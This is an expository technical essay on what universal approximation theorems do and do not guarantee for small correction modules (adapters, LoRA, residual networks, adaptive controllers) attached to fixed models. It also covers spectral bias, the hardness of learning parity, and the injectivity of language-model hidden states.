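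They suggest that the difficulty comes instead from very flat saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some path still leads down. For example, suppose a network learning the parity of n inputs gives both answers a score of ½ whatever the input. Its output begins to correlate with the parity only when the final node and all n/2 nodes that read inputs change. Moving a distance d therefore lowers the loss by at most a constant times d^(n/2 + 1). With 64 inputs and d = 0.1, that is a constant times 10^(−33). The same mechanism may explain hard targets in MLPs, but this is a conjecture.

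### Slowly varying parts come first

Parity is the extreme case of a target that varies quickly, since flipping any input in S changes the answer. Less extreme targets are learnable, but networks usually take longer to fit the parts that vary quickly, a tendency known as spectral bias. The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describe an early test in which the target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lower frequencies first, regardless of their amplitudes.

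*Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) reports that a small MLP, trained to generate images made of one coarse and one fine wave pattern, learned the coarse pattern quickly but had difficulty learning the fine one. A larger image model showed the same imbalance and was still missing some fine detail at the end of training.

*Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) derives the effect exactly for a network with one input and fixed hidden units, where training adjusts only the output layer. Each step reduces the error at frequency j by a fixed proportion, which scales as 1/j⁴. After n steps of size ε, training has resolved frequencies up to about (εn)^(1/4). The residual 0.05 sin(200x) from the earlier example would therefore need about 10,000 times as many steps here as 0.05 sin(20x), which has a tenth of the frequency. Its small amplitude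 does not reduce the number of steps, because each step removes a proportion of the error rather than a fixed amount.

This matters for a correction module whenever the fixed model has already captured the slowly varying part of the target, leaving the rapidly varying part as the residual. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that a noticeable high-frequency error often remains after the training loss has practically stopped improving, so the loss can be misleading. The bias can also be useful if the training residuals are noisy, because the module fits their smooth part before the noise.

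A builder who knows which frequencies matter can reduce the bias toward learning low frequencies first. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) shows that networks first learn the dominant patterns in their input data, and that low frequencies come first only because they usually dominate. When the inputs were waves with frequencies centred on a chosen value, the network learned frequencies near that value before the low ones. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) supply waves at several scales as inputs and let the network adjust how strongly it uses each. Their network learned high-frequency parts faster than comparison networks given the same waves.

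### Where training succeeds

Fitting the training examples is often easy. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that a network with n hidden units can fit any n examples exactly. It can usually do so even with random hidden weights, if the output coefficients are right. With the hidden weights fixed, the squared error is a convex function of these coefficients, and gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to zero error. Similar theorems hold for very wide networks in which all layers are trained but the hidden weights barely change. Zhao cautions that such results may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn useful features.

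A low training error is weak evidence that a network will be accurate on new inputs. In one of their parity experiments, Abbe and colleagues trained on a fixed set of examples until the loss reached 0.01, but accuracy on separate test inputs fell as the starting weights were set further from ±1.

For some structured targets, training provably works on new inputs too. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) studies targets of the form g(θ·x), where θ is an unknown direction, g is an unknown polynomial and the d inputs are independent normal numbers. A network with one hidden layer learns any such target from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the degree of g. Networks whose hidden weights barely move need about d^q examples for degree q, which is about 69 billion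 when d = 4,096 and q = 3.

The result depends on using the same examples more than once. Take g(z) = z³ − 3z with z normally distributed. The average of z·g(z) is 3 − 3 = 0, so no weighted sum of the inputs correlates with the target, and no quadratic function of them does either. The square of the target does correlate with z² − 1, with an average product of 36. A second gradient step on the same example passes the target value through a nonlinear function, so training can use quantities like this square. In an experiment with 1,024 ReLU units and a target of this shape, repeated steps on one set of roughly d examples reached a low test error, but training that used each example once failed to find θ even with far more examples.

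*Learning sum of diverse features* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantees to sums of many such functions along nearly perpendicular directions, though the extension needs more training examples. Both proofs assume that the inputs are normally distributed and that the hidden layer is trained before the output layer, so they do not directly cover a module that takes a language model's hidden states as input. Still, they describe the kind of correction such a module could plausibly learn, one that depends smoothly on a few weighted sums of its inputs.

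### What separates the easy cases from the hard

Small networks can compute all of these targets, but the targets differ in how much a partly correct network improves the fit. If the target is a low-degree polynomial of θ·x, a unit whose weights point slightly towards θ has a usable correlation with the target or with a simple function of it, so training can turn the weights further. In a parity of 2,000 inputs, a unit that depends on only 1,999 of them has no correlation with the answer. For the waves in the lattice result, a unit's weights must point within an angle of roughly 1/√d of the hidden direction for the unit to stay in phase with the wave.

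This signal can be measured before training starts. Abbe and colleagues compare the gradient for the true labels with the gradient for random ones, and prove that if the two are almost identical at the start, noisy gradient descent on a correlation objective stays near chance for a long time. The builder of a correction module can make a similar comparison by shuffling the residuals among the training inputs. A flat loss curve is weaker evidence of failure. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) recounts how, for parities of a few inputs, gradient descent can gradually strengthen the weights on the relevant inputs throughout a long plateau before performance visibly improves.

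## Why the theorem is cited for correction modules

Researchers who attach small networks to fixed models often cite universal approximation. Some cite it as background motivation, others to justify choosing an MLP over a simpler correction, and a few as a guarantee that the module they trained will work.

### Adapters and residual blocks

In *F-Adapter*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025) use the theorem to justify a design choice. They had a pretrained network with a billion parameters that predicts fluid flows, and they wanted to adapt it to new flows without retraining it. They preferred a bottleneck MLP to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix and trains only A and B. Their reason was that the MLP is "in principle, capable of representing any measurable function".

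The MLP did better than LoRA at similar sizes. On a simulated flow at Mach 1, its relative error was 0.55 with 1.16% as many parameters as the fixed model, while LoRA's was 0.64 with 1.37%. But the MLP's error soon levelled off, falling only from 0.523 to 0.513 when the hidden units increased from 16 to 32. On a slower flow, the same increase raised the error slightly, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. A wider module can represent more functions, so the error remaining at these widths is little evidence for or against universality.

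In another of their tests, the required correction was exactly linear in the hidden state, ΔW·h for a known matrix ΔW. An MLP with 64 hidden units had half the error of the best rank-128 approximation to ΔW. The MLP's advantage must come from training on the states that actually occur, which the rank-128 approximation ignores, rather than from its nonlinearity. Apart from a constant, the MLP's outputs lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. Among functions with that restriction, the one with the lowest squared error for a linear target is linear. That function projects ΔW·h onto the 64 directions in which ΔW·h varies most.

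Zhang and Kang's team also state a universal approximation theorem for adapters that requires only that the activation function be continuous and not a straight line. That condition is too weak, because it admits polynomials such as z². But the adapters use GELU, which the theorem of Leshno and colleagues covers.

*ScaleNet* (2025) deepens a pretrained network by applying a fixed layer repeatedly, with a separate light adapter at each repetition. It makes a stronger claim, offering universality as "a theoretical foundation for the effectiveness" of the method. The proof requires the first adapter to map each input patch to a code that identifies the small cube containing it. An adapter with a narrow bottleneck discards some directions in its input, so it cannot do this and the proof does not cover it.

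Wang, Wei and Li (2026), in *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks*, argue that each block of a residual network can supply whatever is still missing, "provided sufficient capacity". They conclude that blocks exist for which the error never grows with depth. Their proof allows a block to output zero, so a network whose error never falls after the first block also satisfies the theorem. Their proof also assumes that the missing part is a function of the current state, which fails if an earlier block has mapped inputs that need different outputs to the same state. Wang (2025), in *A General Method for Proving Networks Universal Approximation Property*, explicitly requires that such inputs stay distinct.

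Wang, Wei and Li's experiments are better evidence than the theorem. During training, they compared the output of every layer, not just the last, with the target, and this lowered the mean squared error on all eight surfaces they tried. The smallest reduction was from 0.0010 to 0.0009, and the largest was from 0.143 to 0.011.

### Controllers

Designers of drones and other machines use small networks to cancel forces that their equations leave out. They write the unknown force as Δ = W·μ(y) + ε, where μ(y) is the vector of hidden-unit outputs for the measurements y, W is a set of ideal output weights, and ε is the error that remains with those weights. The controller adjusts an estimate of W while the machine runs. The universal approximation theorem is the reason to believe that, with enough hidden units, some W makes ε small.

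Used this way, the theorem is a reasonable premise. *Neural Network-Based Adaptive Event-Triggered Control for Dual-Arm Unmanned Aerial Manipulator Systems* (2026), on a drone with two arms, cites "the universal approximation property of deep neural network" to write down the equation, then assumes that the ideal weights are bounded. It cites Kidger and Lyons, whose theorem concerns networks of limited width and unlimited depth. The controller's network has one hidden layer, so Cybenko's theorem would fit better.

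*Online Identification using Adaptive Laws and Neural Networks* (2025) is more careful. It describes a team of drones carrying a load on cables, with six small networks that each take two inputs. It proves that these inputs stay within a bounded set before invoking the theorem.

*A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification* (2025) goes further by claiming the theorem guarantees that, with the right network size and settings, the bound on ε "can be made arbitrarily small". It concludes that the drone's attitude error can shrink to any chosen size. This is fair as a statement about ever larger networks, but the network on a particular drone has a fixed number of units, so its ε has a fixed value that the theorem does not give.

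The clearest overreach is in *Applied Neural Network-Based Active Control for Vortex-Induced Vibrations Suppression* (2025), which concerns a cylinder that shakes as fluid flows past it. The controller's designers infer from universality that the estimated weight matrix "converges to values closely approximating W". But the theorem contains no training procedure, so it cannot imply convergence. Plain gradient updates leave the initial error unchanged in any direction that the data, here the vectors μ(y), never cover, as with the input weights of a bottleneck module.

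### Universality as a reply to sceptics

The theorem is also used more broadly in the debate over machine intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend their claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. The first theoretical reply they address is the argument from universality that, if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a sufficiently large network can represent it.

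They accept that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", but argue that the theorem does not show that training on finite data will find the right parameters. They add that the theorem covers fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas natural systems are open and keep changing. It also requires a stable function to exist, which they doubt because they regard human behaviour as non-ergodic, meaning that what happens to one individual over time can differ from the average over many individuals. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round.

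These objections defeat any argument that rests on universality alone, but the lack of a guarantee does not show that a correction module will fail. The weather is also an open, changing system, yet the module of Farchi and colleagues, trained on data from 2024, improved forecasts for 2025.

### What universality rules out

The theorem rules out one kind of failure, in which no network in the chosen family can approximate the needed correction. Suppose a hidden state contains two independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the fixed model's error equals their product. The product is uncorrelated with both numbers, so the best linear correction is to add nothing, and more examples or longer training would not help a linear module. An MLP with three ReLU units can compute the product exactly. The theorem guarantees that if the needed correction is a continuous function of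 the module's input on a closed, bounded region, a wide enough MLP can approximate it as closely as desired. When an MLP module fails, its builder can therefore work through the checklist of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, and need not conclude that the whole family of networks is unsuitable.

This advantage does not always show up on a training set. Sanchez's adapter learned from 15 facts, and each of its states has 4,096 numbers. If the 15 states are linearly independent, a linear map can assign them any corrections. The difference between linear and nonlinear modules would then appear only on other inputs.

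*Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) uses universality soundly, to remove an objection to a method called MAML. MAML trains a network's starting weights so that a gradient step on a few examples adapts it to a new task. This can seem less flexible than training a network to read the examples and output an answer directly. Finn and Levine proved that a deep enough ReLU network can, after one gradient step, approximate any function of a new input and a set of examples, as long as the order of the examples doesn't matter. MAML therefore has "no theoretical disadvantage in terms of representational power". Since both methods are universal, Finn and Levine compared them in experiments. MAML's starting weights resisted overfitting and performed better on tasks unlike those seen in training.

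Most of the practical appeal of correction modules is unrelated to the theorem. He, Ma and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* that such methods often train fewer than 1% as many parameters as the original model has, and can adapt it to a new task without making it forget old ones. LoRA has the same benefits, even though they describe it as an adapter with the nonlinearity removed, and the theorem requires a nonlinearity.

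Builders also like to start from a model that already works. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) adapts a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. It adds 96 small modules inside the network and one MLP at its output, which together have 29.2 million parameters, or 4.53% as many as the fixed predictor. All the corrections start at zero. *TFM-Retouche* (2026) instead alters the inputs of a fixed model for tabular data, replacing x with (1 − α)x + α·δ(x), where δ is a small trained transformation and α starts at 0.02. The paper's reason is that the fixed model "already carries a strong default performance". Starting near the fixed model protects that performance only at the start of training, because the module can later change answers that were right.

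### Is the residual simpler than the target?

A good fixed model seems to leave the module only a small, easy correction to learn. Liang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning*, try to turn this intuition into theorems. They predict the movement of automated vehicles with a physics model plus a network trained on the physics model's residual. As a reason for this design, they cite Cybenko's result that a shallow network "has the capacity to approximate any continuous function". They then assume that the residual is less steep than the target.

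The earlier residual 0.05 sin(200x) already broke this assumption, although the fixed model there was never far wrong. The same can happen with a curved target, such as sin x on [0, 2π] with a fixed model that outputs sin x − 0.1 sin 50x. The residual is 0.1 sin 50x, so the model is never wrong by more than 0.1. For an error of 0.01, the straight-segment construction took 23 pieces for sin x. The second derivative of the residual reaches 0.1 × 50² = 250, so the segments can be at most √(8 × 0.01/250) = 0.0179 long. Correcting the model therefore takes 352 pieces, about fifteen times as many as learning the target from scratch.

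The number of pieces is proportional to the frequency of the error but only to the square root of its amplitude. Making the error ten times smaller therefore divides the number of pieces by about 3.2, while making it oscillate fifty times faster multiplies the number by 50. Even if the fixed model improved until its residual was 0.025 sin 50x, the module would still need 176 pieces.

Liang and colleagues' conclusion can fail even if their assumption holds. They prove that approximating every function of slope at most L takes a number of pieces proportional to L, and infer that a less steep residual needs a smaller network. But that result is about the hardest function for each L, and a particular residual can need a larger network than a steeper target. For example, the target 2x has slope 2 and takes one unit. If the fixed model outputs 2x − 0.1 sin 10x, the residual is 0.1 sin 10x, which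 has a maximum slope of 1, but the same construction needs 71 pieces to approximate it on [0, 2π] with an error of 0.01.

In their own example, the target is cos x − sin x on [0, 10] and the physics model supplies cos x. The residual −sin x needed about 15% fewer pieces than the target (113 instead of 134 at the tightest tolerance). The square-root rule for amplitude predicts a saving of 16%, much closer to the measurement than the 29% suggested by the √2 reduction in steepness. The saving is modest because the target equals √2 cos(x + π/4), so the residual is the same kind of wave, only somewhat smaller.

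Their result on training speed is less relevant. In the example, gradient descent took 71 steps on the target and 57 on the residual, but it was searching for the input x at which each function is lowest. Training a network changes its weights, not x, and the steepness of the target in x does not by itself determine how long training takes. Their tests on real vehicle data are more persuasive. The combined model was consistently more accurate than a network alone, even with far fewer training samples, so the residual was probably easier to learn there.

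*F-Adapter* also assumes that the needed correction is simple. Zhang and colleagues prove that an adapter's error can fall exponentially with its width, but only if the correction's Fourier coefficients fall faster than a power of the frequency, with an exponent that grows with the number of inputs. To support this assumption, they report that discarding the high-frequency parts of a simulated flow had little effect on the accuracy of a fully retrained model. This result concerns the flow rather than the correction, and if a fixed model already predicts the low-frequency parts well, its errors could lie mainly in the high-frequency parts.

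Builders can test the assumption before training, since they already have the residuals for their training inputs. If very similar inputs have quite different residuals, the correction varies too quickly for a small module, or it depends on something the module does not receive.

### Theorems about the modules themselves

Some recent theorems address small corrections directly and are more relevant than Cybenko's. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, ask when LoRA can turn a fixed ReLU network into a given target network. They begin with a model that has no activation functions and multiplies the input by L square matrices. A LoRA update of rank R to each matrix can change the product by a matrix of rank up to RL, so small updates at many layers add up. Finn and Levine's proof relies on the same effect, because one gradient step on one example changes each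 weight matrix by a matrix of rank one.

Zeng and Lee extend this to ReLU networks by raising the biases until every unit in all but the last layer is always active, which makes those layers linear. If the target has several layers, they assign a group of the fixed model's layers to each target layer. A rank of (width × target depth) / (fixed model depth) is then enough to match the target exactly on a bounded region. The result requires that the target be no deeper than the fixed model and that certain matrices, including the fixed weight matrices, be invertible.

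For a fixed model with 32 layers of width 4,096 and a target with one layer, the formula gives rank 128. The updates then contain 2 × 128 × 4,096 × 32 = 33.6 million parameters, twice as many as the target layer's weight matrix, so training the target network from scratch would involve fewer parameters. The factor of two holds for any width and depth. For Transformers, the architecture of modern language models, the sufficient rank is half the embedding size (the length of the vector that represents each token). A LoRA update of that rank has as many parameters as the square matrix it modifies.

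The theorem does not require the fixed model to have been trained, since randomly generated weight matrices are generally invertible too. Training matters only if it has brought the model close to the target in a particular sense. In the linear case, if the product of the fixed matrices differs from the target matrix by a matrix of rank 64, then 32 layers need updates of only rank 2. Zeng and Lee explicitly leave out optimisation and generalisation, so they do not show that training would find those updates, or find them from a limited set of examples.

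*Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal Plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not assume a pretrained model. It first shows that a network with one hidden layer and a rank-one weight matrix can exactly match any finite set of inputs with single-number outputs. The network projects the inputs onto a direction along which they all differ, then interpolates in one dimension. Because it ignores every change perpendicular to that direction, it can fit all its training examples and still be unable to approximate the target between them.

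Their remedy is to add αI, a multiple of the identity matrix, to each low-rank matrix so that all of the input can pass through. This takes one extra parameter per matrix. Deep networks of limited width built from these matrices are universal approximators for nearly every common activation function. The proof writes each ordinary weight matrix as a product of these simpler ones. Between them, it keeps the inputs to the activation function within a tiny range where the function is almost linear, which in practice would make the network vulnerable to rounding errors.

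Chen and colleagues also calculate the exact number of rank-r factors needed. It is κ/r, rounded up, where κ is the lowest rank that can be reached by subtracting a nonzero multiple of the identity from the weight matrix. A matrix of width 4,096 with κ = 4,096 needs 64 factors of rank 64, which together have twice as many parameters as the original matrix. The construction saves parameters only if κ is less than about half the width, so the matrix has to be fairly close to a multiple of the identity. Chen and colleagues do not analyse training.

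Stagewise refinement is closer to what people intend when they add a correction to a finished model. In *Multigrade Neural Network Approximation*, Zhang, Shen and Xu (2026) study networks built in stages, where each stage freezes the earlier ones and adds a correction for the remaining error. They prove that for any continuous target on the d-dimensional unit cube, there is a sequence of ReLU corrections, with no layer wider than 5d + 1 units, whose error never increases at any input and tends to zero everywhere. This is stronger than Wang, Wei and Li's result, which allows the error to stay the same forever.

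The guaranteed progress can be slow. Each round of stages multiplies the largest error by 1 − ε, where ε must be below 1/(1 + 2^d) for d inputs. With ten inputs, reducing the error tenfold at that rate takes about 2,360 rounds, and a round may contain many stages. The sine-unit networks from the other 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues have a guaranteed rate per layer, and a builder can stop at any layer and resume later. However, the corrections in that proof are computed from averages of the target itself, which the builder of a real module does not have.

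In both constructions, the proof chooses the frozen stages to suit the stages that follow, whereas a correction module has to work with a fixed model that somebody else trained for another purpose. This makes no difference if the model is continuous and the module reads the raw input, because the residual is then also a continuous function on the cube and the multigrade theorem applies to it directly. If the module instead reads a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the residual has to be a function of that state, and the width limit rises to 20,481 units. Zhang, Shen and Xu stress that theirs is not a convergence theorem for gradient descent or Adam, even though their practical method trains each stage on the residual in the usual way.

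## What a correction module can recover from the fixed model's states

A module that reads a state of the fixed model instead of the raw input cannot give different corrections to two inputs that share a state. Kratsios and Bilokopytov (2020) proved in *Non-Euclidean Universal Approximation* that if the state is a continuous function of the input, the module loses universality only when different inputs share a state.

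### When two inputs share a state

Let h be a continuous map from inputs to states, and take any universal family of networks that read the state. The theorem is:

The functions r(h(x)), with r in the family, can approximate every continuous function of x on every compact set if and only if h is injective.

Injectivity is necessary because if h(a) = h(b) for two different inputs a and b, then r(h(x)) has the same value at both. The function |x − a| / |b − a| is 0 at a and 1 at b, so r(h(x)) has an error of at least 0.5 at one of them. Conversely, suppose that h is injective and K is a compact set of inputs. A continuous injective map on a compact set has a continuous inverse, so any continuous target g on K is a continuous function G of the state. A network that comes within ε of G on the set of states therefore comes within ε of g on K.

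Suppose the fixed model returns x₁ + x₂, the target is x₁, and the correction module reads only the fixed model's output. At (1,0) the output and the target are both 1, so the module should add 0. At (0,1) the output is again 1 but the target is 0, so the module should add −1. Because the module reads 1 in both cases, it must add the same correction to both. The best compromise is −0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5 at each input.

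No continuous map from a region of d-dimensional space to fewer than d numbers is injective, which is also why a fixed bottleneck rules out universality. A map to d or more numbers can still fail to be injective. For example, a ReLU layer with as many units as inputs and an invertible weight matrix sends every input whose weighted sums are all negative to the zero vector. The same layer with leaky ReLU is injective, because leaky ReLU has no flat part. Kratsios and Bilokopytov also suggest letting the module read the raw input x alongside the state h(x), since the map x ↦ (x, h(x)) is injective for any h.

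They tested this on California house prices, with a small trained network placed between extra layers. With square ReLU layers, the mean absolute error on test data was 0.876, against 0.320 for the small network alone. With leaky ReLU layers it was 0.318. With a random fixed network it was 0.320 when the trained part also received the raw input. The ReLU version also had square ReLU layers at the output end, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase in error came from lost information about the input.

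Even if a state identifies the input, a module that cannot combine the numbers in that state may be unable to compute the correction. *Universality of shallow and deep neural networks on non-Euclidean spaces* (Ismailov, 2026) extends universality to very general kinds of input by supplying the network with numerical features of them. In the paper's networks with one hidden layer, each hidden unit takes a single feature. If the only features are x₁ and x₂, the network computes a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Such a sum does no better than a weighted sum on the task from the first section (output 1 when exactly one input is 1). Ordinary MLPs avoid this problem because each first-layer unit takes a weighted sum of all the module's inputs.

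### The predictable part of the residual

An average-error version of the theorem shows how much a module can gain when the state does not identify the input. Write e for the residual and m(h) for its average over all inputs that share the state h. For any module r,

E‖e − r(h)‖² = E‖e − m(h)‖² + E‖m(h) − r(h)‖²

where E is the average over inputs and ‖·‖ the length of a vector. The cross term vanishes because, among inputs with the same state, m(h) − r(h) is constant and e − m(h) averages to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on the module. Without a module, r is 0 and the second term equals E‖m‖², so that is the most any module can remove.

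In the example above, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square. The residual is −x₂, with a mean square of 1/3. Among inputs with the same sum s, x₂ averages s/2 by symmetry, so m = −s/2, which has a mean square of 7/24. The module can therefore remove 87.5% of the squared error, and no network that reads only s can remove the remaining mean squared error of 1/24. The best correction is linear in s, so an MLP has no advantage over a single weight.

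Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, use the same decomposition and add a condition for finite data. Suppose training finds the module in its family that best fits n random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that module improves on the fixed model if

E‖m‖² > A + C [B·R_n + B²·√(ln(2/δ)/n)]

A is the error, relative to m, of the best module in the family, and B is the largest possible residual plus the largest possible module output. R_n measures how well the family can fit random noise on n examples. Widening the module can make A small but usually raises R_n. The proof does not give a value for the constant C, so a builder cannot check the condition for a particular module.

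The theorem does not show that DRIFT improves a model's final output. DRIFT adds a module to models that process images and text, so that they can output continuous quantities such as robot movements. During training, the module reads the hidden state together with a mixture of noise, the fixed model's prediction and the correct answer. This mixture nearly always helps to predict the residual, because it contains part of the answer. In use, the correct answer is not available, so the module starts from the fixed prediction plus noise and refines it in steps. The final output did improve modestly in tests with the robot-control model OpenVLA, whose average success rate on one set of simulated tasks rose from 75.5% to 77.7%.

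For a module that reads only the hidden state, E‖m‖² is zero if the fixed model already returns the average correct answer for each state, even if the fixed model makes large errors. Liu and colleagues prove that subtracting the fixed model's prediction does not change the spread of correct answers for a given state, so learning the residual does not reduce the uncertainty that remains once the state is known.

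### Language models almost never merge two prompts

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost never share a last hidden state, even though the state has the same size however long the prompt is. The theorem covers transformers that read text from left to right, and prompts of tokens (words or pieces of words) up to some maximum length. If the starting parameters come from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 any two different prompts have different states at the last token, both before training and after any finite number of gradient steps.

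1. Fix two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's parameters. If every component is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point, then so is this distance. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.
2. The distance is not zero everywhere. For example, one can choose parameters that make the last position copy information from the first token where the prompts differ.
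3. Random starting parameters therefore separate the two prompts with probability 1. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all pairs at once.
4. A gradient step is also an analytic map, and it cannot concentrate a continuous distribution of parameters on a set of volume zero. Training therefore does not create collisions.

The activation function must be analytic, as tanh and GELU are. ReLU is zero for all negative inputs, so a distance built from it could be zero over a whole region of parameters without being zero everywhere. The step sizes must lie between 0 and 1, and the arithmetic must be exact. Even under these conditions, one can build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam,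 but it doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common in practice.

Tests on trained models agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any layer of any model. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model. Storing the weights in 4 bits produced no collisions either. Von Strauss rounded the states themselves. Rounding to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits caused a modest number, mostly in the deepest layers.

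On a real computer, some long prompts must produce the same last hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, that state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries up to about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,863 tokens than possible states. The prompts that share a state are probably strings of random tokens that nobody would type, since ordinary text carries far fewer bits per token.

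### States that are different but close

A language model's prompts form a finite set, so requiring continuity doesn't limit which corrections an MLP can represent, as with floating-point inputs. Injectivity therefore means a wide enough MLP can produce any correction for every prompt from the last hidden state alone. This includes corrections that require facts the fixed model never learned, which the module would have to get from its own training examples.

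The theorem does not require the states to be any minimum distance apart. Suppose that the fixed model in the two-input example returns x₁ + 1.001x₂ and that each input is 0 or 1. The four possible outputs, 0, 1, 1.001 and 2.001, are all different, so the module can correct all four cases exactly. It must add 0 when it reads 1 and −1.001 when it reads 1.001, which takes a slope of about −1,000. If the reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, even the best rule can tell these two cases apart only 69% of the time.

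Among the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues sampled, the closest pair of states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. If the two prompts needed corrections that differed by 1, the module's slope would have to be at least 1,000 in the first layer but only 1.6 in the last. These slopes overstate how much easier the last layer is to read, because most of the increase in distance comes from scale. Von Strauss found that states grow longer with depth and that the gaps stay roughly constant relative to that length. He also found that, for the least sensitive 1% of prompt pairs, the distance a state moves per changed token shrank substantially as prompts got longer.

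Small gaps between states also slow training. Suppose a linear module should output 0 for one state and 1 for another, and the states differ only in one coordinate, which is −δ/2 in the first and δ/2 in the second. A gradient step of size η on the mean squared error multiplies the remaining error in the difference between the two outputs by 1 − ηδ²/2. With η = 0.1, that error halves in 36 steps when δ = 0.62, but takes about 14 million steps to halve when δ = 0.001. Enlarging the coordinate would help, but the builder would need to know which coordinate matters, and any noise in it would grow too.

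Recovering a prompt from its states is possible but requires a search. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, uses the states at every position of one layer. It guesses the tokens in order, running the model to check each guess against the state at that position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, a small and old language model, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, searched for each token's embedding by gradient descent and chose an actual token only at the end. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% after allowing more steps and testing more candidate tokens. Common function words caused most of the failures, because their embeddings lie close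 to many others.

A correction module cannot run such a search and has to read what it needs in one pass. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how much a trained network can recover this way by freezing a language model and training a second network to reproduce the prompt from the last token's final state. For Llama and Qwen models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the second network recovered about 35% of the tokens in 16-token passages, 11% to 13% at 64 tokens and under 6% at 512. In smaller transformers that Badger trained himself, learning to predict the next token barely improved recovery, which was 5.0% at 512 tokens, against 4.7% for an untrained model.

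The size of the state does not explain these low figures. Badger also trained encoder-decoder pairs to reproduce their input, and one pair with a different architecture and a state of 1,024 numbers got 92% of tokens right at 512 tokens. Predicting the next token usually requires only a few facts about the preceding text, so training does not reward keeping the rest easy to read. This matters little for a correction that depends on features the model already uses for its predictions, but it makes a correction that depends on the exact wording of an early sentence much harder.

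### Hidden states, output scores and text

Some modules read the scores that a language model assigns to each possible next token. In principle, these scores contain all the information in the final hidden state h. The model computes them as s = Uh, so if the matrix U has rank d, the dimension of h, then h = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀs. In most current models, h here is the state after normalisation, and its original length cannot be recovered from the scores. Lee and Kondor (2026) proved in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models give identical scores for every input, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map, assuming that each model's U has rank d and its states span all d dimensions.

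Converting scores to probabilities removes only a constant shared by every token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) accordingly extends the injectivity theorem from last hidden states to next-token probabilities, under the same assumptions. A module with 64 hidden units needs 262,144 input weights to read a state of 4,096 numbers, but about 8.2 million to read 128,000 scores. A module that receives only the few highest scores needs far fewer weights, but the injectivity guarantee no longer applies.

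Text carries much less information. If a model always picks the token with the highest score, its next token carries at most 17 bits about the prompt, and many prompts produce the same token. For example, if a model answers "yes" both when asked whether 7 is prime and when asked whether 9 is prime, a module that reads only the answer cannot correct the second answer without making the first one wrong. If the module also reads the question, the remedy of Kratsios and Bilokopytov solves this problem. Large amounts of randomly sampled text are more informative, because the model's probabilities can be estimated from them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* proves that, with unlimited samples, the hidden instruction that produced them fits them better than any other instruction.

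### How powerful should a probe be?

Interpretability researchers face a similar question when they use probes, which are small models trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a fixed model's hidden states. A correction module is a probe whose prediction changes the output. When a probe succeeds, the property may be explicit in the states, or the probe may have computed it from other information in them.

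In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control that gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that also does well on random labels can memorise, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the states. They recommended judging probes by the gap between their accuracy on the real task and on the random labels, and found that popular probes did poorly on this measure. In 2020 Tiago Pimentel and co-authors argued instead for using the most accurate probe available when the aim is to estimate how much information the states contain, since a weaker probe gives a looser estimate. They also pointed out that the states cannot contain more information about a property than the sentence itself.

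The injectivity theorem strengthens Pimentel's argument and makes the question he posed less interesting. If the last hidden state identifies the prompt, it contains all the information about every property of the prompt, in random models as well as trained ones. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. Badger's results show that this can matter little in practice, because a small module cannot use information that a large trained decoder cannot extract.

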